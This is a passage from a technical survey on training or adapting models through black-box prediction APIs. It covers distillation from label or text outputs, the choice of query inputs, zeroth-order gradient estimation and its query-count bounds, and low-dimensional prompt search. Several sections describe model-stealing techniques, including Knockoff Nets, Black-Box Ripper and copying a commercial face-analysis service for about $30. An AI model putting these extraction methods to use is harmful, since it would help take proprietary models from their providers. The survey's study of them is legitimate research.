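and applies a softmax with a temperature of 0.3. With three classes, a forest photograph at distance 2 from pasture and 4 from river gets the soft label (0.78, 0.18, 0.04). If both distances double, it gets (0.95, 0.05, 0.003). Photographs far from every boundary thus get confident labels, and nearby classes get more probability than distant ones.

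Wang puts the simple halving search at around 100 queries and tested the full search with 1,000 to 20,000. If these figures are per photograph, the 160 EuroSAT photographs would need around 16,000 queries with the simple search and between 160,000 and 3.2 million with the full one. They would need only 160 if the API returned probabilities.

Soft labels improved accuracy only slightly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a student trained on true labels alone scored 77.3%. Soft labels from the simple search raised this to 77.9%, and those from the full search raised it to 78.3%. Using distances to the nearest training pictures of other classes, which requires no queries, gave 77.7%.

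Wang's full method beat distillation from the API model's real probabilities, which scored 77.8%. The comparison is not quite fair, because Wang tuned the temperature for the new method but ran ordinary distillation at a temperature of 20. Wang also reported the best test result among several query budgets. A customer with plenty of unlabelled photographs would probably do better to use 16,000 queries on 16,000 new photographs than on 160 old ones.

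### Only text

Customers of chat models usually get only text. The standard method is then sequence-level distillation, which means fine-tuning the student on text that the API model generated. *SODA* (2026) calls it the de facto baseline for models of this kind. With $N$ prompts $x_i$ and one answer $y_i$ to each, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_t \ln q(y_{i,t} \mid x_i, y_{i,<t})$$

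where $y_{i,t}$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{i,<t}$ is everything before it. Each token serves as a hard label for its position. Some providers' text includes the model's reasoning as well as its answer, which gives the student more to learn from.

The API model draws its answers at random from its own distribution $p$, so the answers still carry information about the probabilities. Averaged over many draws, the loss on one prompt is

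$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[-\ln q(y \mid x)\big] = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

where $H(p)$, the entropy of the API model's answers, doesn't depend on the student. Training on enough samples therefore has the same effect as training on the full soft label.

Repeated sampling takes relatively few queries to show whether a model's answers are split between two classes, but many more to show how it ranks the unlikely ones. If a chat model answers "forest" 70% of the time, 100 repeated queries give an estimate with a standard error of about 5 points. A class with a probability of 1% needs about 300 queries to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. Repeated sampling fails if the service always returns its most likely answer.

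Sequence-level distillation has two further weaknesses. The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ is large whenever the student gives low probability to something the API model might write, so a small student spreads its probability over answers it can't produce well. The student also trains only on the API model's text, so when it makes a mistake, it has to continue from text unlike its training data.

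On-policy distillation deals with the second problem by training the student on answers it wrote itself. The usual version needs the teacher's probability for every token of those answers, which a text-only API does not return. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, replaced these probabilities with the score $D$ of a second local network, the discriminator. For each prompt, it compares a stored answer $y_T$ from the API model with an answer $y_S$ from the student, and trains on the loss

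$$-\ln \sigma\big(D(y_T) - D(y_S)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

which falls as the API model's answers score higher than the student's. Reinforcement learning then makes the student's higher-scoring answers more likely. The two networks have to train together. With a frozen discriminator, the student found a way to earn high scores with overlong answers after about 300 steps.

Ye and colleagues collected one GPT-5 Chat answer to each of 200,000 prompts and needed no more queries. GPT-4o compared the students' answers with its own reference answers, on a scale where 50 means equally good. A student with 14 billion parameters scored 50.0 before distillation, 50.6 after sequence-level distillation and 52.1 after distillation with the discriminator. GPT-5 Chat scored 51.7. This scale barely separates student from teacher, since they were less than two points apart even before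 distillation. The human ratings are more convincing. In almost every comparison, raters preferred the discriminator method's answers more than half the time and the alternative's less than 30% of the time.

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, proved what an ideal discriminator would learn. Up to a constant for each prompt, its score is

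$$\ln \frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}$$

The discriminator thus estimates, from text alone, how much more likely an answer is under the API model than under the student. This target shifts as the student changes, so Ma and colleagues stabilised it by drawing half of the discriminator's comparisons from a pool of the student's recent answers. The discriminator then keeps training on the student's earlier faults even when the latest student happens not to make them.

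They reused 192,014 of the stored GPT-5 Chat answers and tested a student with 7 billion parameters. Under the judge that showed the largest gains, the student averaged 42.4 before distillation, 43.2 after sequence-level distillation, 45.1 with the original discriminator and 47.0 with the pool. Under another judge, the four scores ranged only from 48.1 to 49.9. Nearly 200,000 queries therefore produced a modest improvement in general chat, and sequence-level distillation accounted for at most one point of it.

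*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gains in mathematics. For each problem, the API model wrote four answers, then compared them with the student's eight attempts to produce 4 to 12 marking criteria. It marked each attempt against these criteria, and the student trained on the marks. With GPT-5.2 as the API model, a student with 4 billion parameters improved from 24.2% to 65.0% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest. The discriminator method reached only 27.5%. A simpler baseline that gave each attempt a single mark reached 62.5%, so most of the improvement seems to come from marking the student's own attempts, and only a little from the detailed criteria.

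Hong and colleagues also ran the method with an open teacher, whose probabilities they could read. Over four mathematics contests, the student averaged 45.9% with marks and 32.8% with on-policy distillation from token probabilities. The teacher tended to give wrong solutions a higher likelihood than right ones, so its probabilities were a poor guide to correctness. The marking method also had the teacher check the work, so the result doesn't show that text carries more information than probabilities.

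Each problem needs at least 13 calls (four to generate answers, one to list the criteria and eight to mark the student's attempts), and up to 101 if every criterion takes a separate call. The training set has roughly 17,000 problems, so the total is between 220,000 and 1.7 million calls. The customer can't reuse the marks in another run, because a different student would write different attempts.

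### Which inputs to send

A customer with a task of their own usually has suitable inputs already, but someone who wants to copy a model may have none. Much of the research on choosing inputs assumes the latter situation. Most of it dates from 2018 to 2021 and concerns small image classifiers, so the figures below are historical, although *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) still uses the Knockoff Nets procedure as one of its two test attacks. The inputs least like a customer's own photographs are the artificial pictures that Bărbălău, Cosma and colleagues (2020) evolved by trial and error in *Black-Box Ripper*.

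| Inputs | Source | Queries | API model's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's own unlabelled photographs | Liang and colleagues | About 55,000 | 48.9% | 75.6% |
| Unrelated public photographs | Orekondy and colleagues | 60,000 | 76.5% | 68.0% |
| Photographs chosen from a pool that includes the right classes | Orekondy and colleagues | 10,000 | 76.5% | 68.3% |
| A few real pictures and blends of them | Wang | Not reported | 79.3% | 74.6% |
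| Pictures evolved by search | Bărbălău and colleagues | Not reported | 82.5% | 79.0% |
| Altered noise, with labels only | Wang | Around 400 million | 79.3% | 59.5% |

The tasks differ, so each student is comparable only with the API model in its own row. In the DINE experiment, the API model had learned from computer-generated images, and the user had real photographs of the same 12 kinds of object. With only one query per photograph, the student outperformed the API model by a wide margin. This is the only row where a student does that, and also the only one where the student has a full set of pictures from the task it will face.

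Unrelated photographs can work well as queries. Orekondy and colleagues copied a classifier of 200 bird species using photographs from ImageNet, which covers about 1% of those species. The classifier's answers were often meaningless because it had to name a bird species even for pictures of furniture, but the student still learned to recognise birds that were not in its training photographs. Across four classifiers, students trained on random public photographs reached 81% to 96% of the API model's accuracy. They also copied a commercial face-analysis service for $30, reaching 76% to 82% of its accuracy. Such services charged $1 to $2 per thousand queries, so $30 bought 15,000 to 30,000 queries.

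Both the student and the API model in the bird experiment started from networks trained on ImageNet, which may explain much of the success. The student already had useful visual features and mainly needed to learn how the API model mapped them to species. The survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021) describes a later replication that supports this explanation. The method worked well even across different architectures, provided that both networks were pretrained.

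Choosing photographs as the answers come in can save queries. Orekondy and colleagues sorted their pool by category and gave each category $z$ a preference $H(z)$, which a softmax turned into its probability $\pi(z)$ of supplying the next query. After each answer they computed a reward $r$ and updated the chosen category:

$$H(z) \leftarrow H(z) + \alpha\,(r - \bar r)\,(1 - \pi(z))$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size and $\bar r$ is the recent average reward. The other categories moved the opposite way. When the pool included pictures from the API model's own training set, this reached 68.3% on birds with 10,000 queries, where random choice took 60,000. With unrelated pictures the savings were small, and on a medical task the student sometimes got worse.

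The best reward in the favourable case was the API model's confidence. Active learning, in which a program chooses examples for people to label, normally prefers uncertain ones, but here an uncertain answer mostly meant that the picture was irrelevant to the task. All the EuroSAT customer's photographs are relevant, so the customer could sensibly query the ones the student finds hardest.

Blending images helps when only a few are available. A 2020 method called active mixup blends pairs of images into many new ones and sends the API those the student is least sure about. In Wang's comparison on CIFAR-10, it came within about three points of distillation with the full training set.

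Black-Box Ripper needs no pictures from the task. It starts with a generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers into a picture, trained on some unrelated collection. To get a picture that the API model confidently assigns to class $y$, it draws 30 such lists, queries the API with the resulting pictures, and keeps the 10 with the smallest error

$$\sum_i (\hat y_i - y_i)^2$$

where $\hat y$ is the API's answer and $y$ is 1 for the wanted class and 0 elsewhere. It fills the other 20 places with randomly altered copies of the best 10 and repeats this for up to ten rounds. In one run, a generator trained on cats and dogs produced a cat among leaves and branches, which the API model classified as a squirrel monkey with 99% confidence.

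The search helps most when the available pictures are very unlike the task. With a generator trained on six unrelated classes, the student reached 69.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the Knockoff Nets method reached 36.4% using the same six classes. With 90 classes, the scores were closer, at 79.0% and 74.5%. Bărbălău and colleagues set no limit on queries, and their settings allow more than 200 queries for each training picture, so 50,000 pictures could take over ten million queries.

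Wang's version for label-only APIs starts from random noise and moves it away from the decision boundaries. It used 8,000 pictures per class and 5,000 queries to build each soft label. This gives the 400 million queries in the table, which exclude those used to make the pictures. Other methods train the generator through the API, and they also need millions of queries, while Knockoff Nets needs thousands, according to *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023).

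## Estimating a gradient from queries, and why it takes so many

To tune an input prompt through the API, a customer estimates the slopes of the loss by changing the prompt slightly, querying again and seeing how much the loss changed. Each comparison gives one number, but the prompt for satellite photographs has about 37,000 adjustable values, and the loss has a slope for each.

### One number at a time

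Write $w$ for the prompt's adjustable numbers, $d$ for how many there are, and $f(w)$ for the loss on one photograph. The simplest estimate is the finite difference, which moves one number by a small amount $h$, the probe size:

$$\hat g_i = \frac{f(w + h e_i) - f(w)}{h}$$

Here $e_i$ is a list with 1 in position $i$ and 0 everywhere else. The whole gradient takes $d+1$ queries, one for each number and one for the unchanged prompt. A symmetric version moves each number both ways and takes $2d$:

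$$\hat g_i = \frac{f(w + h e_i) - f(w - h e_i)}{2h}$$

A central difference is more accurate than a one-sided difference because curvature changes the loss by the same amount on both sides, so subtracting one loss from the other cancels its effect. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to $h^2$ instead of $h$, where $h$ is the step size.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, counts the calls an attacker needs to estimate one gradient for a 200 × 200 colour image. The image has 120,000 values, so the estimate takes 120,001 calls, or 240,000 with symmetric differences. The textbook concludes that no API would allow this in a manageable time. Calls can run in parallel, so time may not be the main obstacle, but at the 0.18 cents per image that Zhang and colleagues paid for GPT-4o, the 120,001 calls would cost $216.

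The EuroSAT prompt is smaller and takes 37,001 queries per photograph. A single step of gradient descent, with the gradient averaged over all 160 training photographs, takes 5.9 million queries.

### All the numbers at once

A customer can also move every number together, in a random direction $u$ of length 1, and measure the slope along that direction. Averaging over $q$ such directions gives

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{j=1}^{q} d\,\frac{f(w + h u_j) - f(w)}{h}\,u_j$$

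Each term distributes one measured slope among all the numbers in proportion to how far each moved. The squared entries of a unit vector average $1/d$, so without the factor $d$ the estimate would be $d$ times too short on average. The estimate takes $q+1$ queries per photograph, and the customer can choose $q$. BAR, the reprogramming method of Tsai and colleagues, uses this estimator.

The formula would still be right on average without the $-f(w)$, because the random directions average to zero. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) describe this one-point estimator in *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* and note that it is not commonly used because of its high variance. With a loss of 1 and a probe of 0.01, it would multiply each direction by 100 (before the factor $d$), when the true slope along that direction might be 0.005.

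Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, or SPSA, is an older method of the same kind. As Spall (1998), in *An Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization*, sets it out, it perturbs all the numbers by a random vector $\Delta$ and estimates

$$\hat g_i = \frac{f(w + c\Delta) - f(w - c\Delta)}{2c\,\Delta_i}$$

where $c$ is the probe size. The numerator is the same for every $i$, so two queries are enough whatever $d$ is. The entries of $\Delta$ are usually +1 or −1 at random. Dividing by ±1 is the same as multiplying by it, which makes SPSA a symmetric random-direction estimate with $q = 1$.

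Random directions are still a standard tool. *ZOPGA-KD* (2026) uses them to make pictures for distillation when the customer has none. It starts from noise and changes the picture step by step to raise the API model's confidence in a chosen class. If the confidence is still below 0.3 after 300 iterations, which take at least 600 queries, it discards the picture and starts again.

### How far off the estimate is

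Two queries for 37,000 slopes sounds like a bargain, so it is worth working out how good the estimate is. Suppose the probe is small enough for the loss to be linear over that distance. If $g$ is the true gradient, then $f(w+hu) - f(w) = h\,(g \cdot u)$, and one direction gives

$$\hat g = d\,(g\cdot u)\,u$$

Since $u$ has length 1, the squared length of this estimate is $d^2 (g \cdot u)^2$. No direction is special, so $(g\cdot u)^2$ averages $\lVert g\rVert^2/d$, and the squared length averages $d\,\lVert g\rVert^2$. The estimate itself averages $g$. Its expected squared error is therefore $d\,\lVert g\rVert^2 - \lVert g\rVert^2$, and averaging $q$ independent directions divides that by $q$:

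$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat g - g\rVert^2 = \frac{d-1}{q}\,\lVert g\rVert^2$$

With one direction and 37,000 numbers, the estimate's error is typically 192 times as long as the gradient, which makes it less accurate than guessing zero for every slope.

An estimate that is too long does little harm if the customer takes small steps, so the direction matters more than the length. The cosine of the angle between estimate and gradient is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Its typical size is

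$$\frac{\lVert g\rVert}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat g\rVert^2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (d-1)/q}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{q}{d}} \quad\text{for } q \ll d$$

For the EuroSAT prompt this gives:

| Directions | Queries per photograph | Typical cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 101 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 0.16 |
| 10,000 | 10,001 | 0.46 |
| 37,000, at random | 37,001 | 0.71 |
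| 37,000, one number at a time | 37,001 | 1.00 |

A cosine of 0.005 means an angle of 89.7 degrees.

No other formula can get much more out of the same queries, because the $q$ differences measure how the loss changes only within the space that the $q$ directions span. On average, that space contains a fraction $q/d$ of the gradient's squared length, which again limits the typical cosine to $\sqrt{q/d}$ unless the customer knows something about the gradient beforehand.

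The last two rows of the table differ because independent random directions partly overlap and leave gaps. Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019) prove in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* that the number of random directions needed for an accurate gradient is proportional to $d$. In simulations, they find that the constant of proportionality is well above 1, its value for finite differences. By the formula above, reducing the typical error to half the gradient's length takes about $4d$ random directions, or 148,000 for EuroSAT.

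All of this is for one photograph and one step. With $B$ photographs in each batch and $S$ steps, training takes

$$Q_{\text{train}} = S\,B\,(q+1)$$

queries. A modest run of 1,000 steps with 16 photographs and 10 directions comes to 176,000. With a single direction it comes to 32,000, and the 160 queries that distillation needs in total would last for five steps. The customer can't economise by using different photographs for the two sides of a difference. Two photographs can easily differ by 1 in their losses, which a probe of 0.01 would turn into a false slope of 100.

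### Noise that averages out

Gradient descent may not need accurate gradients. The errors point in a new direction at each step, while the small correct part always points the same way, so the errors should cancel over many steps. Spall claims that, under fairly general conditions, SPSA is as accurate as finite differences after the same number of steps, with $d$ times fewer measurements. In one of Spall's applications, locating buried objects from electrical measurements, SPSA took about 4 minutes, while finite differences would have taken 6 to 7 hours.

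The errors do average out, but only if the steps are small. Suppose the slope of the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and the customer moves from $w$ to $w - \eta \hat g$. Then

$$\mathbb{E} f(w - \eta \hat g) \le f(w) - \eta\lVert g\rVert^2\left(1 - \frac{L\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{d+q-1}{q}\right)$$

The second term in the brackets is the damage done by moving in useless directions on a curved surface, and it grows with the estimate's squared length. The best step size is $\eta = \frac{1}{L}\cdot\frac{q}{d+q-1}$, and the guaranteed improvement is then

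$$\frac{\lVert g\rVert^2}{2L}\cdot\frac{q}{d+q-1}$$

With the exact gradient, the last fraction would be 1, so a step along one random direction makes $1/d$ as much progress as an exact step.

A customer can therefore use 37,001 queries per photograph to measure the gradient and take one exact step, or take 37,000 tiny steps at two queries each and make about the same progress with 74,000. Using ten directions per step requires 40,700. The number of directions per step, $q$, makes little difference because the total stays between $d$ and $2d$ until $q$ exceeds $d$. With batches of 16 photographs, a million queries give the progress of one or two exact steps.

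In *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, Nesterov (2011) observed this penalty in an experiment. On a standard test function with $n$ variables, ordinary gradient descent took 7,654 steps to reach the highest accuracy tested. The random-direction method took about 31,000 blocks of $n$ steps each, or around $4n$ times as many steps. Nesterov attributes the factor of 4 to a cautious step size. Berahas and colleagues similarly conclude that random directions have no advantage over finite differences in standard optimisation methods.

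Spall's result describes the late stage of a search in which every measurement contains fresh noise. That noise affects each slope equally under SPSA and finite differences. SPSA adds a second error, because all the other slopes contribute to each estimate, but this error vanishes as the search nears the optimum and the slopes approach zero. Only the measurement noise then remains, and SPSA gets the same accuracy as finite differences from far fewer queries. A customer who starts with a blank border and an API that gives repeatable answers is in nearly the opposite position, with large slopes and little noise.

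The calculation assumes that the loss may curve by $L$ in every direction. If it curves strongly in only a few, the useless part of each step raises the loss less, so the customer can take larger steps. Lowering the effective dimension like this is a more promising way around the penalty, and several methods try to do it.

### Guarantees and limits

The calculation above covers only one step, but several theorems cover whole runs. They differ mainly in their assumptions about the loss and noise.

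Nesterov proved the basic result for convex losses, which are bowl-shaped, so that every local minimum is a global one. Later papers usually cite the 2017 version, written with Spokoiny. With exact values, normally distributed directions and a step size of $1/(4(d+4)L)$, the loss over $N$ steps exceeds the minimum by an average of at most

$$\frac{4(d+4)LR^2}{N+1} + \frac{9h^2(d+4)^2L}{25}$$

where $R$ is the distance from the starting point to the best one. The first term shrinks with more steps and the second with smaller probes. Getting within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum takes a number of steps proportional to $d/\varepsilon$, where gradient descent needs $1/\varepsilon$.

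The loss of a neural network is not convex. Ghadimi and Lan (2013), in *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*, covered this case using a random sample of data at each step. They assume that the gradient changes at a limited rate and varies by a limited amount between samples, and that both evaluations in a difference use the same sample. The number of queries needed to reduce the expected squared length of the gradient to $\varepsilon$ is then proportional to $d/\varepsilon^2$, or $d/\varepsilon$ if there is no sampling noise. This guarantee is weaker than in the convex case, because the method finds a point where the loss is nearly flat but not necessarily low.

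These are upper bounds, and a better algorithm might in principle beat them. Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, largely ruled this out for convex losses. They consider a search region of radius $R$, slopes with a typical length of at most $G$, and two evaluations on the same sample at each step. After $k$ steps, their method has an error of order

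$$\frac{RG\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{k}}$$

With gradients, the $\sqrt d$ disappears. They also prove that once $k \ge d$, no method using only function evaluations can improve on the rate with the $\sqrt d$ by more than a constant factor. The hard cases in the proof are linear functions. With $m$ evaluations per sample, the best possible error is of order $RG\sqrt{d/(mk)}$. This depends on the total number of evaluations, $mk$, so here too it makes no difference whether the customer uses them for more directions per step or for more steps.

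The limits are worse when the API gives different answers to the same query. *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, 2012) assumes that each evaluation has its own random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. After $T$ queries, the worst-case error of any method is at least of order $\sqrt{d\sigma^2/T}$, even for smooth, strongly convex losses, which curve upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. With noisy gradients, the error on such losses falls as $1/T$, so halving it takes twice as many measurements instead of four times as many. Duchi and colleagues, extending a proof from *On the Complexity of Bandit and Derivative-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2012), show that general convex losses need at least $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ queries, up to a constant, with one noisy evaluation per sample.

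Exact answers do not always remove the penalty either. *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization* (Kerger, 2026) studies deterministic methods for minimising convex losses that may have sharp corners, to an accuracy proportional to $1/\sqrt d$. Gradient methods need a number of queries proportional to $d$, while methods that see only exact values need at least $d^2/\log d$, up to a constant. The gap between the known upper and lower bounds had been open since 1996. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, an OpenAI model, found the proof, and Kerger supplies a version checked in the proof language Lean.

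| Result | Setting | Queries with values only | With gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesterov | Smooth, convex, exact values | $d/\varepsilon$ suffice | $1/\varepsilon$ |
| Ghadimi and Lan | Smooth, not convex, paired evaluations | $d/\varepsilon^2$ suffice | $1/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Duchi and colleagues | Convex, paired evaluations | $d/\varepsilon^2$, the best possible | $1/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Duchi and colleagues | Convex, one noisy evaluation per sample | At least $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ | $1/\varepsilon^2$ |
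| Jamieson and colleagues | Smooth, strongly convex, fresh noise | At least $d\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2$ | $1/\varepsilon$ |
| Kerger | Convex with corners, exact values, $\varepsilon \sim 1/\sqrt d$ | $d^2$, up to logarithms | $d$ |

The table leaves out constants, so it shows how the number of queries grows but can't be used to predict a bill. Jamieson and colleagues also warn against comparing their result with those for paired evaluations, because the two treat noise differently. For a customer, the number of queries depends on whether the API always returns the same output for the same input. If it does, the only randomness is in the choice of photographs, which the customer can hold fixed across a pair of evaluations, and the number of queries grows by a factor of $d$. If it doesn't, the factor can be $d^2$, which is 1.4 billion for the EuroSAT prompt.

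A lower bound means that every method will do at least this badly on some loss of the given kind. A customer's loss may be much easier, so these theorems don't rule out methods that do better by exploiting its structure.

### How far to move the prompt

So far we have assumed that the probe is small enough for the loss to be linear and that the API is precise enough to register the change, but in practice these requirements conflict.

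A large probe biases the estimate, because the difference then reflects the average slope over a stretch of the surface. More precisely, the random-direction formula estimates the gradient of a smoothed version of the loss. With normally distributed directions, Nesterov bounds the resulting error by $\tfrac{h}{2}L(d+3)^{3/2}$, which grows quickly with the number of dimensions $d$. A small probe amplifies noise, because the estimator divides any error in the outputs by $h$.

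For one-sided finite differences, Berahas and colleagues add the two effects together. If each reported value is off by at most $\epsilon$, the error in one slope is at most

$$\frac{Lh}{2} + \frac{2\epsilon}{h}$$

which is smallest at $h = 2\sqrt{\epsilon/L}$. To guarantee an estimate whose error is at most a fraction $\theta$ of the gradient's length, the gradient has to be at least $2\sqrt{dL\epsilon}/\theta$ long. Suppose the customer is trying to raise the probability of "forest", with $L = 1$ and $\theta = 0.5$. If the API rounds to two decimals, $\epsilon$ is 0.005 and the gradient needs a length of at least 54. A move of one fiftieth of a unit in the right direction would then have to raise the probability from 0 to 1, which no sensible classifier does. With six decimals the required length falls to 0.54.

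Rounding hides most of the changes that a small probe causes. Suppose the gradient of the forest probability has length 1. The slope along a random direction is then about 0.005, so a probe of 0.01 changes the probability by 0.00005, perhaps from 0.60312 to 0.60317. The API returns 0.60 both times, and the estimated slope is zero. About one pair in 190 falls on either side of a rounding boundary, and the reported change is then 0.01, which is 190 times too large. Across all 160 photographs, fewer than one answer would change on average.

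The customer would need a probe of about 2 to change the second decimal reliably, and the loss is unlikely to be close to linear over that distance. With $L = 1$ and a target accuracy of 0.01, Nesterov's theorem limits the total change to the prompt to about 0.0006, which would change the loss by roughly three millionths. A customer who gets two decimals therefore has to use probes thousands of times larger than the theorem allows.

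Randomness in the answers is another reason to use a larger probe. Liu and colleagues warn that if the probe is too small, noise can dominate the difference. A chat model that writes confidence scores may give different scores for identical queries, and a standard deviation of 0.01 between them would be modest. At that level of noise, a customer using a probe of 0.01 would have to repeat the pair of queries 74,000 times to make the random error as small as the slope, compared with about seven times for a probe of 1.

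Image files also limit the precision of the input. An ordinary file stores each colour value as one of 256 levels, about 0.008 apart on a scale from −1 to 1. A random probe of length 0.01 changes each of the image's 37,000 values by only about 0.00005. Rounding in the file leaves nearly all of them unchanged and moves around 200 by a whole level, so the API model receives a different change from the one in the customer's formula.

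Coarse outputs may still show which of two prompts did better. Jamieson and colleagues prove that, under common kinds of noise, a method that sees only such comparisons can reduce its error as fast, in terms of the number of queries $T$, as one that sees the values. The number of dimensions $d$ is again the obstacle, because their comparison method needs a number of queries proportional to $d^3/\varepsilon^2$. That is reasonable for ten adjustable numbers but infeasible for 37,000.

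## Ways to make zeroth-order methods need fewer queries

The lower bounds grow with $d$, the number of adjustable values, because in their hardest cases all of those values matter, which is rarely true of trained networks. If the loss depends mostly on a few combinations of values, a search can need far fewer queries than in the worst case. Several methods rely on this, and others avoid most of this dependence on $d$ by taking gradients from a second model on the customer's own machine.

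### Which dimension counts

The earlier calculation of progress per step assumed that the loss might curve equally strongly in every direction. Suppose instead that a matrix $H$ of second derivatives describes the curvature, that no direction curves downwards, and that $L$ is the largest curvature. After a step of size $\eta$ based on one random direction, the expected loss is roughly

$$f(w) - \eta\lVert g\rVert^2 + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\left(\lVert g\rVert^2\,\mathrm{tr}H + 2\,g^\top H g\right)$$

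where $\mathrm{tr}H$ is the sum of the curvatures over all directions. Since $g^\top H g$ is at most $L\lVert g\rVert^2$, the best step size improves the loss by at least

$$\frac{\lVert g\rVert^2}{2L}\cdot\frac{1}{r+2}, \qquad r = \frac{\mathrm{tr}H}{L}$$

The ratio $r$ is the effective rank of the curvature. It equals $d$ when every direction curves equally, so the old penalty returns, but it can be far smaller when only a few directions curve much. If $r$ were 100 for the EuroSAT border, 102 random steps at two queries each would make as much progress as one exact step, using 204 queries per photograph instead of 37,001. The customer would need to take larger steps but wouldn't need to know which directions curve.

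The figure of 100 is illustrative. A low effective rank doesn't increase the slope along a random direction, so an API that rounds to two decimals still hides it.

The best evidence for low effective dimension comes from methods that don't use an API. MeZO fine-tunes a language model by applying SPSA to all its weights, using two forward passes per step. It needs much less memory than backpropagation, which has to store many intermediate results. Lang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Powering Up Zeroth-Order Training via Subspace Gradient Orthogonalization*, ran methods of this family on a model with 13 billion weights. If the number of steps had to grow with the number of weights, such a run would need billions of steps.

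The word "query" can be confusing here, because in these papers it means a pass through a model whose weights the user holds and changes. No prediction API lets a customer do that. Lang and colleagues' method, ZO-Muon, needed only 24.7% of MeZO's queries to reach 90% accuracy on SST-2, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative. That saves computing time, but it isn't much help in estimating an API bill.

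ZO-Muon treats each layer's weights as an $m \times n$ matrix $X$. It draws a random $m \times r$ matrix $P$ with perpendicular columns of length 1 ($r is a chosen width, not the effective rank above) and shifts $X$ only by $P\Psi$, where $\Psi$ is an $r \times n$ matrix of random numbers. The variance of the estimate then grows with $rn$ instead of $mn$. The method multiplies the estimate by $P$ to get a full $m \times n$ matrix, and a step from the Muon optimiser evens out the strengths of the directions in it.

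The method estimates $PP^\top G$, a projection of the full gradient $G$. A random $P$ keeps only a fraction $r/m$ of the gradient's squared length on average, whatever the gradient's rank. Lang and colleagues argue that the projection loses almost nothing because fine-tuning gradients have low rank, with a small number of directions accounting for 99.99% of their squared length. But the projection would be lossless only if the columns of $P$ spanned those directions, which a random draw doesn't ensure. In their experiments the projected version still trained faster than MeZO and two earlier low-rank methods, LOZO and SubZero, so the gain seems real even though the low-rank argument doesn't fully explain it.

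### Searching a random subspace

An API customer can apply a similar idea to the prompt. Sun, Shao and colleagues (2022), in *Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service*, tuned a prompt of 50 artificial words for RoBERTa, an openly available language model that played the part of the API model. Each artificial word is a list of 1,024 numbers, so the prompt $p$ has 51,200. They searched over only 500 numbers, $z$, and computed the prompt as

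$$p = p_0 + Az$$

where $p_0$ is a starting prompt made of random vocabulary words and $A$ is a random matrix that stays fixed throughout.

Searching a random subspace works if there are many good prompts, even though a subspace of 500 dimensions contains only about 1% of the gradient's squared length. In three-dimensional space, a random line almost certainly misses another given line but almost certainly hits a given plane. Likewise, if a good prompt has to satisfy only a few hundred conditions and is otherwise free, a random subspace with slightly more dimensions than that will usually contain one. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work in which tuning a few hundred numbers, projected at random onto all of RoBERTa's weights, gave 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning.

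They searched for $z$ with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that samples candidates from a normal distribution. In each round it draws 20 candidates, measures the loss for each, and then moves and reshapes the distribution towards the better ones. CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the candidates, so moderately coarse outputs harm it less than they harm finite differences. The loss still has to be informative, because results were much worse when the researchers replaced cross-entropy with accuracy, which is all that an API returning only labels would allow.

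With 16 labelled examples per class, the method averaged 73.0 over seven language tasks. Tuning the same kind of prompt with exact gradients averaged 63.5, a hand-written prompt 62.6, and fine-tuning the whole model 78.9. The paper's abstract says that the method surpasses full fine-tuning, but this is true only of a version that averaged 83.9. For three tasks about pairs of sentences, that version started from a prompt already trained on MNLI, a large public dataset. About half of that version's gain came from a rise from 46.6 to 83.8 on SNLI, which is the same kind of task as MNLI.

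Sun and colleagues set a limit of 8,000 API calls, but each call carried the whole training set. If each input counts as one query, the limit is 256,000 queries for a two-class task and 1.8 million for the 14-class task. A customer with 160 EuroSAT images would need 1.28 million queries for the same search.

The API must also accept lists of numbers in place of words, which commercial text APIs don't. Image APIs accept any picture file, so a customer could tie the 37,000 border values to 500 numbers in the same way. But the results for RoBERTa don't show whether good borders are common enough for a random subspace to contain one.

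### A small network that draws the prompt

A customer can also choose the subspace with some knowledge of images. Oh, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *BlackVIP*, replaced the fixed border with a small network that draws a different prompt for each picture. A frozen encoder, trained beforehand on ImageNet without labels, turns the picture $x$ into a list of features. A tiny trainable decoder combines these features with a trainable vector for the task and produces a pattern $h_\phi(x)$ as large as the picture. The API receives

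$$\tilde x = \mathrm{clip}\big(x + \epsilon\, h_\phi(x)\big)$$

where $\epsilon$ sets the strength of the pattern and clipping keeps the colours within the valid range. The customer tunes only $\phi$, which has about 9,000 values. The border in BAR has 37,000, and a standard trainable frame 69,000.

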